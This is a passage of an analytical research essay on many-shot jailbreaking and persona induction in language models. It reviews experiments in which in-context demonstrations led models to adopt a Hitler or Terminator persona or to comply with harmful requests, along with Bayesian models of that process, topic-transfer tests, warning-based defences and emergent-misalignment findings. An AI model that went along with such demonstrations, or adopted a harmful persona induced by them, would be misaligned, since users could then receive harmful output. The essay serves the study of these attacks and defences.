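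Berczi and colleagues also made the persona conditional on formatting tags. They mixed Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary replies in which an AI says, for example, that it has no birthplace, and put the tags around the Hitler facts only. When the test question had the tags, the model identified as Hitler nearly 100 per cent of the time. Without them, it stayed closer to the usual assistant. Moving the tags to the AI replies reversed the pattern. The model had evidently learned a rule for when to use each character, so learning a rule and inferring a persona can happen together.

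In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then put the ordinary AI replies in the prompt. The replies recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment when the model had made two passes through the training data, but only 14 per cent after five passes. With the less trained versions, the first four to eight replies made the model more likely to identify as Hitler. The researchers suspect that the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and triggered the persona before the content of the replies could counteract it.

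Some personas were easier to elicit than others, and the ranking of models changed with the character. After 32 examples of facts associated with the murderous Terminator of the 1984 film, Llama gave evil responses about 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1, which had resisted the Hitler persona better, gave them about 44 per cent of the time after a single example. Facts about American presidents produced president-related answers 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

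Three other sets of examples, on German cities, Israeli dishes and archaic bird names, produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples in the prompt. Earlier researchers had obtained broad changes by training on these sets. Berczi and colleagues infer that a prompt changes the persona only if it points to a coherent character who appears widely in the pre-training data. Even the commenter who criticised Marks and colleagues' theory had found the bird-name result from training harder to explain away than the insecure-code result, but it did not carry over to prompts.

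### Whether the model is playing a part

A reader who tried a version of the experiment on Llama was more sceptical. Given 15 questions and answers, the model sometimes wrote that the user seemed to be assembling someone's profile, then described that person's likely views in the third person. To the reader, this looked like following an implied instruction to play a role rather than selecting a persona. However, the reader had put all the answers in the user's message, where they give little evidence about the assistant, while the paper by Kim and colleagues presents the facts as ordinary turns of conversation.

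The objection still applies despite the difference in format, because Berczi replied that the team had seen the same thing. The models work out that the user wants them to adopt a persona and try to infer which one, so inducing a persona through examples is "largely role-play". Berczi argued that this is still a kind of persona induction, since many of the models also take on the character's typical behaviour. It may differ from training only in whether the model is "aware" that it is playing someone. The team's first results were mixed, with some responses showing awareness of the imitation, in the first or third person, and others showing none.

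The reply is a partial concession, because "Answer as the person these examples describe" is itself a task, which a model could recognise just as it recognises translation. The persona would then be what the task requires. But the prediction that separates personas from simpler rules still applies, because the model must supply traits that no example showed. Whether the model is aware of the role matters for other questions, such as whether an instruction to stop would work, but it may matter little to the user. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone tricked by a chatbot into sending real money gains nothing from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. The same applies to harmful instructions from a model that is only playing a compliant assistant.

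Philosophers and AI researchers also disagree about what it means for a model to take on a persona. *Role Playing vs Self Modelling* discusses an exchange between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, a proponent of the persona selection model, about whether a model merely plays a character or realises it. Lindsey saw an apparent symmetry between a model's portrayal of the assistant and its portrayal of someone like John F. Kennedy. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three positions: the model has the persona's mental states, it simulates the persona, or it generates text in which the persona is a fictional character. The paper defends the third, partly because it explains the same data as the others with fewer difficulties. If all three explain the same data, behavioural evidence about demonstrations will not show which is correct.

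*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) measured how far the change goes using probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal states whether it represents a statement as true. According to a post on the same work, role-play changes what a model says, while the training that produces emergent misalignment also changes what it represents as true. Training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate a persona did not change what it represents as true, so the difference between prompting and training cannot alone explain the result.

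Berczi had suggested that training makes a persona more than role-play, but the team's follow-up complicates this too. *PersonaScope: Measuring How Deeply LLMs Adopt Personas* reports that a model can fully adopt a persona's voice while its behaviour stays much the same, and that in most cases its values drifted little. In GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, a two-sentence description in the system prompt changed the model at least as deeply as training did. A commenter doubted this result, citing work in which prompting and training gave quite different results on adversarial questions, and wondered whether model size explained the discrepancy.

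### From a famous man to a compliant assistant

The Hitler experiment shows that chat models can infer a character from examples in a prompt and extend it to subjects the examples didn't cover. Harmful demonstrations may not work the same way, because they don't identify a particular person. A few biographical facts can identify one person, and the pre-training data contain a great deal about that person. But two hundred compliant answers could come from a criminal, a careless chatbot, a libertarian or a model that never had refusal training, and these characters have little in common apart from their compliance.

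The bird names are a closer parallel because they suggest a type of writer, not an individual. They changed nothing when they were put in a prompt. If the compliant assistant is a similar type, we should expect the demonstrations to produce compliance and not much else.

However, a control experiment in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives some evidence that models can infer types of people from a prompt. The researchers used the truth probe to measure how much biographical facts in the prompt protected falsehoods that a historical figure believed, compared with other falsehoods. Facts about the right figure gave a gap of 0.88. Facts drawn at random from 14 other figures still gave 0.67, though they described no single person, and unrelated trivia gave 0.33. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on identifying anyone. The researchers suggest that biographical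 facts in general make the model favour views people held in the past. The bad advice that Afonin and colleagues used to produce in-context emergent misalignment does not identify an individual either.

A compliant AI might also be a more familiar character than a nineteenth-century birdwatcher. Fiction contains many machines that obey any order, and online discussions of chatbots often describe versions without restrictions. It is uncertain whether this makes the character coherent enough for a model to infer from its answers alone.

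About six facts were enough for Llama to identify as Hitler half the time, whereas many-shot compliance can take hundreds of demonstrations. This difference doesn't show whether the two effects have the same cause. They could have different causes, but a persona account would also predict that compliance takes more examples, because a compliant answer is weaker evidence of who is speaking than a birthplace is, and refusal training directly opposes compliance. GPT-OSS models resisted both effects, the 120B version in Berczi and colleagues' experiment and the 20B version in Dai and Patel's. This may suggest a common cause, but the developer could also have trained against each problem separately.

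The tagged prompts also make the persona explanation harder to refute. If a model can confine a persona to questions with a certain tag, it might also confine a compliant persona to questions about fraud. Refusals on other topics would then not rule out a persona. To keep the explanation testable, its defenders would have to say when a model should confine a persona to one kind of question and when it should use that persona more widely.

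## A probability model that fits both explanations

Both explanations treat demonstrations as evidence, either about which task to perform or about who is answering. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine evidence with prior expectations, and several groups have applied it to in-context learning. Their equations predict how compliance grows with the number of demonstrations, and can also be used to ask precisely what refusal training changes.

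### Inference over latent concepts

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked why GPT-3 can read a few famous names paired with nationalities and supply the nationality for the next name, even though ordinary text rarely looks like a list of worked examples. They proposed that this ability comes from the coherence of ordinary documents. A biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that recognizes a biography will predict the next sentence better. They use the term "latent concept" for the hidden property that a document's sentences share. On their account, pre-training teaches the model to infer latent concepts, and the model does the same with a prompt, where the concept is whatever the examples have in common.

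The model's prediction is an average over the possible concepts:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The second factor is the concept's probability after the model has read the prompt. As examples accumulate, nearly all the probability can shift to one concept, and the model then behaves as if it had selected that concept.

Xie and colleagues proved that this happens in an artificial setting, where each concept is a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Prompts differ from natural documents because they jump between unrelated examples, such as from one person's nationality to another person's name, which a biography wouldn't do. The proof shows that the model can still infer the right concept if each example carries enough information distinguishing it from other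 concepts to outweigh the errors these jumps introduce. Longer examples help because they carry more information. The researchers also trained small networks on synthetic documents, and the networks learned from examples in the prompt, an ability that depended on the documents having latent concepts.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes one idealised model whose in-context error is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of candidate components and τ is the context length. Because this bound grows only with the logarithm of N, a model can search many more candidates without a proportionally longer prompt.

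The original proof assumes that the prompt's concept could have appeared in the model's pre-training. For this reason, *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) classifies the Bayesian account as an explanation of skill recognition, which is close to what Pan and colleagues call task recognition.

In this theory, a concept can be any hidden information that helps with in-context learning, according to the same survey. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses the same updating rule but defines the concept as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which makes it a task. Marks and colleagues reason in the same way about personas, and the mathematics does not favour either choice.

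### Prior plus evidence

Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Under C, the assistant complies with harmful requests. Under R, it is the ordinary assistant, which usually refuses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to that evidence. Dividing the expression for C by the one for R gives

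P(C | demonstrations) / P(R | demonstrations) = [P(C) / P(R)] × [P(demonstrations | C) / P(demonstrations | R)]

If the demonstrations are independent of one another once we know which hypothesis is true, the last ratio is a product with one factor per demonstration. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence from demonstration 1 + … + evidence from demonstration n

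The log-odds of C are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of R. The evidence from a demonstration is the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under C than under R. If every demonstration supplies the same evidence e, the posterior log-odds are L = L₀ + ne, where L₀ is the prior log-odds. To recover the probability of C, we use

P(C | demonstrations) = 1 / (1 + exp(−L))

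This function is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. A fixed step in log-odds changes the probability very little when it is close to 0 or 1, and a lot when it is near one half. For example, suppose C has a prior probability of 0.1 per cent and each demonstration is three times as likely under C as under the alternative. The probability of C is then 2.6 per cent after three demonstrations, 42 per cent after six, 95 per cent after nine and 99.8 per cent after twelve. Each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, but the model's answers would change little at first, then abruptly, then little again. The curve Berczi and colleagues found for the Hitler persona has this shape.

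Refusal training could change either term. If it lowers only the prior, the curve keeps its shape and moves to the right, because C reaches even odds after −L₀/e demonstrations and L₀ is now more negative. If it lowers e, each demonstration has less effect, and at e = 0 no number of demonstrations would have any. For lasting protection against long prompts, lowering e therefore matters more than lowering the prior.

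This simple version doesn't produce the power law that Anil and colleagues reported. −log P(C) falls linearly with the number of demonstrations while C is very improbable, then shrinks exponentially once C is probable. Defenders of the Bayesian account therefore have to show that their curve fits the data about as well as a power law does, or modify the equation.

### What post-training changes

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the curves. For two competing behaviours, their law is

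P(next example) = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the demonstrated behaviour and ρ₋ that of the alternative. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that each behaviour gives to an example of the demonstrated kind. The efficiency, K, scales how much information each example carries, so two demonstrations at K = 0.5 provide as much evidence as one at K = 1. The law is the same updating rule in another form. It averages P₊ and P₋, weighting each by the probability of its behaviour after n demonstrations, and each demonstration adds K log(P₊/P₋) of evidence. As n grows, the curve approaches its ceiling, P₊. The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical, so the law describes average behaviour.

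They first tested it on small networks trained on text from five hidden Markov models in equal proportions. Because they had made the data, they knew the correct prior was one fifth for each source. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. Efficiency rose with the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. When they fitted each law to the first 5 per cent of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law. But when they used the first 10 per cent, the power law did slightly better on average across the five model sizes.

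They then imitated post-training by further training the networks on only one source. Small amounts of this supervised training strongly changed the prior but left the networks' knowledge of the other sources largely intact, so examples could bring the suppressed behaviour back. Larger networks needed more training before the prior shifted. By contrast, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, altered the probabilities within every source, including the favoured one, and all the laws fitted the curves worse as training went on.

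The real models were seven instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tests covered reasoning, common sense, three personality traits and HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. The average error, as a fraction of the average probability, was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say only that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning, because laws not based on Bayesian learning fit about as well.

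The averages obscure the Bayesian law's poor fit for some models on harmful requests, which matter most here. On HarmBench, its error was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.81 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.21 for Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the quantity the law was predicting. None of the other laws did much better. The HarmBench test recorded only the probability of a fixed compliant opening phrase that began every demonstrated answer. Dai and Patel's experiment showed that a model may copy such a phrase and still refuse, so part of the curve may reflect copying.

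Arora and colleagues compared the base and Instruct (chat) versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see what alignment changes. Instruct had lower priors for harmful compliance and for the three personality traits. But with enough examples, the posterior probability of the demonstrated behaviour approached its maximum in both versions. The researchers conclude that alignment lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but did not reduce how readily the model could learn it from examples.

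The other fitted values complicate this conclusion. Each personality test has two values of P₊ because the researchers separately fitted answers that express the trait and answers that reject it.

| Test | K, Instruct | K, Base | P₊, Instruct | P₊, Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Psychopathy | 0.064 | 0.155 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.61 and 0.63 |
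| Machiavellianism | 0.067 | 0.160 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.62 and 0.61 |
| Narcissism | 0.026 | 0.109 | 1.00 and 0.98 | 0.62 and 0.53 |
| Common sense (CREAK) | 0.222 | 0.399 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Reasoning (LogiQA) | 1.539 | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

If post-training had changed only the priors, the two versions would have the same K and the same P₊. On HarmBench, the ceiling fell from 0.85 to 0.39. Taken literally, this means that Instruct would use the compliant opening less than half as often as Base even after unlimited demonstrations, and a lower prior cannot have that effect. On the personality tests, the ceiling rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1, so a long prompt could make the aligned model show the trait more strongly than the unaligned one.

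The differences in K are harder to interpret, because the evidence from each demonstration also depends on P₋. Learning can be slower despite a higher K if the two behaviours give the examples similar probabilities. The parameters can also partly compensate for one another in a fit, so I would not rely heavily on any single number in the table. The safer conclusion is that Instruct starts lower and that demonstrations still move it a long way. This agrees with Anil and colleagues, who found that post-training raised the starting point of the curve without reducing its exponent.

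Arora and colleagues use the term "task" for what the model infers, even when the test is a psychopathy questionnaire. Other researchers have used the same questionnaires and called the inferred thing a "persona".

### Persona questions and flipped labels

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, appeared in 2025, with a revision in March 2026. Its main experiments use five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each question presents a statement and asks whether it is something the assistant would say. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always giving the same answer.

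The researchers included up to 128 answered questions in the prompt as earlier turns of the conversation. They measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would give the answer that fits the persona, and averaged it over 100 random sequences for each number of questions.

The model modifies the simple equation by assuming that the evidence from the nth demonstration shrinks as a power law, n^(−α), rather than staying constant. The total evidence from N demonstrations is then roughly proportional to N^(1−α) instead of N. If α is 0.5, four times as many demonstrations supply only about twice as much evidence. This correction comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). It helps the model fit the data, but an ideal reasoner would have no reason to discount later examples that were independent of the earlier ones.

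The paper also adds steering, which means changing a model's internal state while it runs. The researchers averaged the internal state over answers that fit a persona, subtracted the average over answers that don't, and obtained an activation direction for that persona. They then added a multiple m of this direction at one layer. A positive m pushes the model towards the persona and a negative m pushes it away. Their final equation is

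log-odds of the persona = am + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. A sigmoid turns the log-odds into a probability, as before. Steering adds the same amount to the log-odds however many demonstrations there are, so it moves the whole curve left or right. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change in the prior, because the effect doesn't depend on what the prompt contains.

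Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes more probable than its alternative:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Without steering and with α = 0.5, N* = (−b/γ)², so making the prior log-odds twice as negative would quadruple the number of demonstrations needed.

The equation fitted held-out data well. Its predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and its predictions of the crossing point correlated at 0.97. The average correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B took on the personas after only a few examples. For traits that the model already favoured, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

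These correlations are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. For each model and persona, the researchers fitted four parameters to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of demonstrations. They tested the equation on held-out neighbouring steering strengths for the same persona, not on a new persona. The data also run smoothly from near 0 to near 1, so any flexible S-shaped surface would correlate strongly with them.

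When steering was too strong, the model's answers drifted towards chance, and in phi-4-mini-instruct steering had no clear effect. Once rescaled to equal length, directions computed from prompts with several demonstrations also had a weaker effect than a direction computed from a single question. This fits poorly with the idea that steering and demonstrations move the model along the same line, and Bigelow and colleagues have no explanation for it.

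The paper's most useful experiment for deciding between a task and a persona doesn't involve a persona. The model had to label sentences of financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the demonstrations rotated the labels so that each word stood for a different sentiment. The researchers computed a steering direction from the difference between rotated and normal labels. They then fitted the same equation to the probability of a rotated answer, and the correlation on held-out data was 0.96. The model needed substantially more demonstrations than it did for the personas, but the equation can fit this difference with a lower prior or weaker evidence.

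Rotating three labels is almost purely a task and involves no character. Yet it produced the same kind of S-shaped learning curve as psychopathy, and steering moved that curve in the same way. So neither the curve nor a direction that makes the behaviour more likely is evidence of a persona.

### Three hypotheses and ten demonstrations

Bigelow and colleagues considered only a concept and its opposite, which they note as a limitation. Harmful demonstrations raise at least three possibilities. A model that has seen only examples about fraud might still refuse harmful requests, comply only with those about fraud, or comply with all of them. An invented example shows how these possibilities compete.

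Suppose that, before any demonstrations, the model gives a probability of 0.989 to the ordinary assistant, 0.010 to an assistant that complies only on topic 1, and 0.001 to one that complies on everything. A demonstration of compliance on topic 1 is three times as likely under either compliant assistant as under the ordinary one. A demonstration on any other topic is three times as likely under the assistant that complies on everything, and equally likely under the other two.

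Five demonstrations on topic 1 multiply the numbers for both compliant hypotheses by 3⁵, or 243. The three numbers become 0.989, 2.43 and 0.243, which are 27, 66 and 7 per cent of their total. If five demonstrations on other topics follow, only "complies on everything" predicts them, so its number is multiplied by 243 again and rises from 0.243 to 59.05, while the other two don't change. Its share is then about 95 per cent.

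| Hypothesis | No demonstrations | Five on topic 1 | Five on topic 1, five on other topics | Ten on topic 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 98.9% | 27% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Complies on topic 1 only | 1.0% | 66% | 4% | 91% |
| Complies on everything | 0.1% | 7% | 95% | 9% |

After five demonstrations, the two compliant hypotheses have a combined probability of 73 per cent, and both predict compliance on a new question about topic 1. Only the broad hypothesis, at 7 per cent, predicts compliance on other topics. The last column shows that more demonstrations on topic 1 hardly raise its probability. Both hypotheses predict those demonstrations equally well, so the narrow one stays ten times as probable as the broad one, which can therefore never exceed one eleventh, or about 9 per cent. A prompt about one topic could make compliance on that topic almost certain and still have little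 effect on others, whereas a varied prompt of the same length would spread compliance widely.

These results depend on the invented priors. If we swap them, so that "complies on everything" starts at 0.010 and the narrow hypothesis at 0.001, five demonstrations on topic 1 are enough to raise the probability of the broad hypothesis to 66 per cent. This ordering could be right, since pre-training text may well contain more assistants that will help with anything than assistants that help only with fraud. How far compliance spreads from a narrow prompt therefore depends on the model's priors as well as on the examples.

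These calculations hold whether "complies on everything" is the compliance rule or a compliant persona. To include both, we can divide its prior equally, giving each 0.0005. The two predict every demonstration equally well, so after the ten varied demonstrations each has a probability of about 47 per cent. If the rule had started four times as probable as the persona, it would still be four times as probable after a thousand demonstrations. The model's compliance depends only on the sum of their probabilities, which follows the same curve however the prior is divided.

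Fitting learning curves more precisely therefore won't show whether the examples teach a rule or elicit a persona. The curve measures how much probability has moved to hypotheses that predict compliance, and both the rule and the persona predict it. The examples would favour one hypothesis if they had another feature that it predicted better. A contemptuous tone, for instance, would favour the persona, but an experimenter who recorded only whether the model complied could still mistake the result for faster learning of the rule.

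Researchers can separate the two explanations by testing the model on inputs where their predictions differ. For example, a misaligned persona might give harmful answers to two in five harmless questions, while a compliance rule gives none. If each has a probability of 47 per cent after the demonstrations, the model should give harmful answers to about 19 per cent of harmless questions. If the rule has all the probability, the model should give no harmful answers to them. Testing only harmful requests would not distinguish these two cases.

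A rate of 19 per cent would be ambiguous. The model might give weight to both the rule and the misaligned persona, or it might have adopted a milder character that gives harmful answers 19 per cent of the time. After a harmful answer, a second harmless question in the same conversation could help distinguish the two. If the model gives weight to both the rule and the persona, its own harmful answer is strong evidence for the persona, so the rate on the second question should rise to about 40 per cent. If it has adopted the milder character, the rate should stay at 19 per cent.

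## Compliance with harmful requests on topics the examples never touched

The simplest input for which the hypotheses predict different responses is a harmful request on a topic the demonstrations never covered. Anil and colleagues tried such requests on Claude 2.0. They had a model write thousands of harmful questions in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and regulated content such as illegal goods. In most of their experiments, the demonstrations and the final request came from the same category. After four demonstrations, Claude 2.0 answered fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in each category. After 205, it answered 73 per cent of the requests about deception, 68 per cent about discrimination, 57 per cent about regulated content and 39 per cent of the violent or hateful ones.

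For the mismatch test, they kept the final requests on deception and varied the categories of the demonstrations. Demonstrations from the discrimination category alone failed to produce compliance, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations about deception.

In an appendix, the researchers tested each category with demonstrations drawn from the others. In most categories, compliance was lower than with matching demonstrations, although it kept rising as the number of demonstrations grew. Transfer to deception, the example in the main text, was therefore unusually complete. The appendix has no further tests of narrow demonstrations, so the evidence that they fail comes from one pairing of topics in one model.

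Some members of the team independently repeated the work with 200 HarmBench requests in six categories. After 128 demonstrations from a mix of categories, Claude 2.0 complied with 31 per cent of the requests. It complied somewhat more often when the demonstrations came from the request's own category, mainly in shorter prompts. HarmBench has too few requests in each category to fill these prompts without repeats, so repetition could explain part of the difference. In the mixed prompts, the categories with the least compliance also had the fewest demonstrations. Anil and colleagues therefore caution against concluding that Claude 2.0 was especially well defended in those categories. The pattern also fits the idea that part of what the model learns stays tied to the topic.

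### Transfer from a few examples

Researchers had already seen transfer in much shorter prompts. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the Wei and colleagues who flipped labels, picked 20 requests at random from AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests, and used them as demonstrations for the others. The 2023 version of GPT-4 answered none of the AdvBench requests without demonstrations and 81 per cent with 20. On requests from HarmBench, the share it answered rose from 11 to 65 per cent.

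According to the paper, the demonstrations in these prompts did not have to be relevant to the request, but its main experiments do not control for topic. Twenty requests drawn at random probably cover several kinds of harm, so these prompts resemble Anil and colleagues' varied condition much more than their narrow one.

Demonstrations of refusal also transferred to new requests. In Vicuna, a small open chat model, ten harmful demonstrations produced 87 per cent compliance. Placing two refusals before them, also on other requests, reduced this to 56 per cent. The models evidently took something from both kinds of example that they could apply to a new question.

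Wei and colleagues explain the transfer with a small probability model. They treat a chat model as a mixture of two sources of text, a harmful one with weight λ and a safe one with weight 1 − λ. Each harmful demonstration supplies at least Δ of evidence, measured as a log-ratio, for the harmful source. They prove that the model's expected harmfulness comes within ε of the harmful source's once the number of demonstrations k satisfies

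k ≥ (1/Δ) × [ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)]

With invented values of λ = 0.001, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, eleven demonstrations are enough. If safety training makes λ a thousand times smaller, the number rises only to eighteen, because it depends on the logarithm of λ.

The theorem assumes that learning transfers from one topic to another, so it doesn't explain why this would happen. It assumes that a single harmful source answers every kind of harmful request, and that the demonstrations and the final request come from the same distribution. If the model had one source for discrimination and another for deception, the proof would not apply to a prompt that moved between them. Anil and colleagues' narrow condition tests the single-source assumption, and Claude 2.0 did not behave as it would if that assumption held.

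### What the mismatch test rules out

A mapping that applies only to the topics of the examples cannot explain why a model complies with requests about deception after demonstrations that exclude deception. The topic-bound hypothesis therefore fails for varied prompts, provided that the categories are really separate, which is in some doubt. Anil and colleagues' charts show no fraud category, but their appendix lists one, and its description of the deception category also covers fraudulent schemes. If the varied prompts included fraud, some of their demonstrations were close to the target topic.

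The kind of answer may also matter. The paper prints one sample from each category, and the answer on discrimination argues for a prejudiced opinion, whereas the others give instructions. Claude 2.0 may have learned to give instructions whenever someone asked how to do something harmful, which is wider than a single topic but narrower than "answer whatever the user asks". It could have learned this from the varied examples but not from examples of prejudiced argument, which would explain why it complied only after the varied ones. Repeating the narrow condition with each of the other categories would show whether variety of topic or type of answer made the difference.

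The narrow failure is harder to reconcile with the persona explanation. If any harmful answer were enough to suggest an assistant without scruples, a long series of discriminatory answers should have done so, and that assistant should have been willing to help with deception.

A defender of the persona account could reply that demonstrations on one narrow topic fit a narrower character just as well as a broadly unscrupulous one. Plenty of people hold prejudiced opinions and would still refuse to help a stranger spread disinformation. As in the earlier worked example with three hypotheses, adding more demonstrations on one topic cannot favour the broad hypothesis over a narrow one that predicts them equally well. This reply is better than claiming that each narrow demonstration is weak evidence. That claim is unlikely to be true, because a similar number of varied demonstrations was enough,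 and there is no obvious reason why an answer about discrimination should be weaker evidence of an unscrupulous assistant than an answer about illegal goods.

Adding more discriminatory examples to the prompt would help distinguish between the two replies. If the narrow evidence is merely weak, the model should eventually start complying with harmful requests about deception. If a narrower character explains the examples equally well, compliance with those requests should level off at a low rate however long the prompt becomes.

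The rule "answer whatever the user asks" also predicts that a model shown examples about discrimination will comply with requests about deception, unless a narrower rule starts out more probable for the model. With that assumption, the rule fits both halves of the mismatch test. A compliant persona and a misaligned persona each fit too, if the model infers them only from varied examples.

None of these broad hypotheses explains why mismatched demonstrations were less effective in most categories. If Claude 2.0 had inferred only a general rule, or a character who helps with anything, leaving a topic out of the examples should not have reduced its compliance on that topic. The lower compliance suggests that the model also gave some weight to narrower hypotheses, or that its resistance differed between topics and matching examples overcame it more easily.

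A model that refuses may still have learned something general from the examples. In the mismatch test, Anil and colleagues measured the share of replies that were harmful, not log-probabilities, so discriminatory examples could have made answers about deception a hundred times more probable and still left them too rare to appear. In Dai and Patel's test with fixed opening phrases, 87 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals began with the neutral phrase from the demonstrations, although Gemma-4-31B almost never copied a phrase into a refusal.

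Some evidence also suggests that different kinds of harmful output share a mechanism inside the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues for this, partly on the basis of an experiment with pruning, which removes selected weights from a network. After training on a narrow set of harmful data, a pruned version of Qwen2.5-14B gave substantially more aligned answers to open-ended questions than the unpruned one. If one mechanism produces harmful answers on every topic, then the limits of transfer must come from whatever controls when the model uses it. A failure confined to certain topics would then reflect how refusal works, and would reveal little about how the model represents the demonstrations.

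### The length of the prompt

The task and persona explanations both assume that the content of the demonstrations caused the compliance. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) reports that long prompts without any harmful examples can also weaken refusal, which supports the rival explanation that length alone is responsible. Compliance on new topics cannot rule out this explanation, because a general weakening of refusal would affect those topics too.

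The narrow condition works as a control for length. If only length mattered, a long series of discriminatory exchanges should weaken refusal about as much as a varied series with the same number of exchanges, yet only the varied series produced compliance about deception. Dai and Patel provide a similar control in newer models with their mixed prompts. They cut every exchange to at most 2,000 characters to make the prompts more similar in length, and the share of harmful exchanges still made a difference.

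Anil and colleagues' tests of defences also suggest that prompt length does not fully explain compliance. Before and after a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations, they placed a short warning that the model might be about to face a trick and was free to refuse. Compliance fell from 61 to 2 per cent. Placing twenty demonstrations of refusal at the start reduced it only to 54 per cent. The warning made the prompt slightly longer, so Claude 2.0 could still refuse at that length when warned.

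The warning's success is less helpful for telling the other explanations apart, because an instruction could cancel an implied request to imitate, stop a model from applying a learned rule, or shift a persona. It is a little surprising under a simple persona explanation, because a few sentences of warning would have to outweigh 205 exchanges.

Kim, Lee and colleagues also found, in direct conflict with the mismatch test, that varied demonstrations had no consistent advantage over demonstrations on a single topic in Llama and Qwen models. They suggest that the disagreement may come from the source of the examples, since they used public datasets while Anil and colleagues generated their own. Their prompts also contained other material, which could have hidden an effect of topic. Even so, the evidence that variety matters is weaker than it would seem from the Claude 2.0 result alone.

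### Compliance and misalignment

Compliance with harmful requests on new topics does not show how the same model would treat a user who asks for something harmless. The most direct comparison between compliance and misalignment comes from training experiments.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, the practical counterpart of the compliance rule. During post-training, OpenAI filtered out safety-related questions and refusals, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering every query. The model scored 7 per cent on the paper's misalignment test, and its misaligned answers came from only a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

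The researchers then trained the same helpful-only model on incorrect answers. It became highly misaligned, to about the same degree as safety-trained versions of GPT-4o. Willingness to answer anything did not produce broad misalignment by itself, and training a model to refuse did not prevent misalignment once it learned from bad answers.

The 7 per cent still matters. A model that goes along with whatever a user seems to want could harm that user without malice, so harmful advice to someone in distress is weaker evidence of a misaligned persona than harmful advice to someone asking about savings. A good test has to use questions where the model can harm the user only by going against what the user seems to want.

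*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) is designed to measure misalignment separately from willingness to comply with harmful requests. Its prompts do not lead the model towards a harmful reply, so a high score reflects misalignment that the model initiates. Each model's score is the difference between the scores of a version trained on insecure code and a version trained on secure code, because training on harmless data can also weaken safety. The paper cites a finding that such training raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 per cent in one class of models. Insecure code produced no emergent misalignment in seven of the models the paper covers, which have between 4 and 120 billion parameters.

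The choice of questions also affects how misaligned a model looks. According to the same paper, the original study of emergent misalignment, by Betley and colleagues, found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower rate is slightly below the helpful-only model's score, but the tests and scoring differ, so the comparison means little. The spread of bad behaviour across unrelated questions is a better sign of misalignment than any single rate.

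Many-shot demonstrations might temporarily turn a chat model into a helpful-only model. A helpful-only model wrote the answers in Anil and colleagues' demonstrations, so a chat model that correctly inferred what sort of assistant wrote them would arrive at one that complies without being generally malicious.

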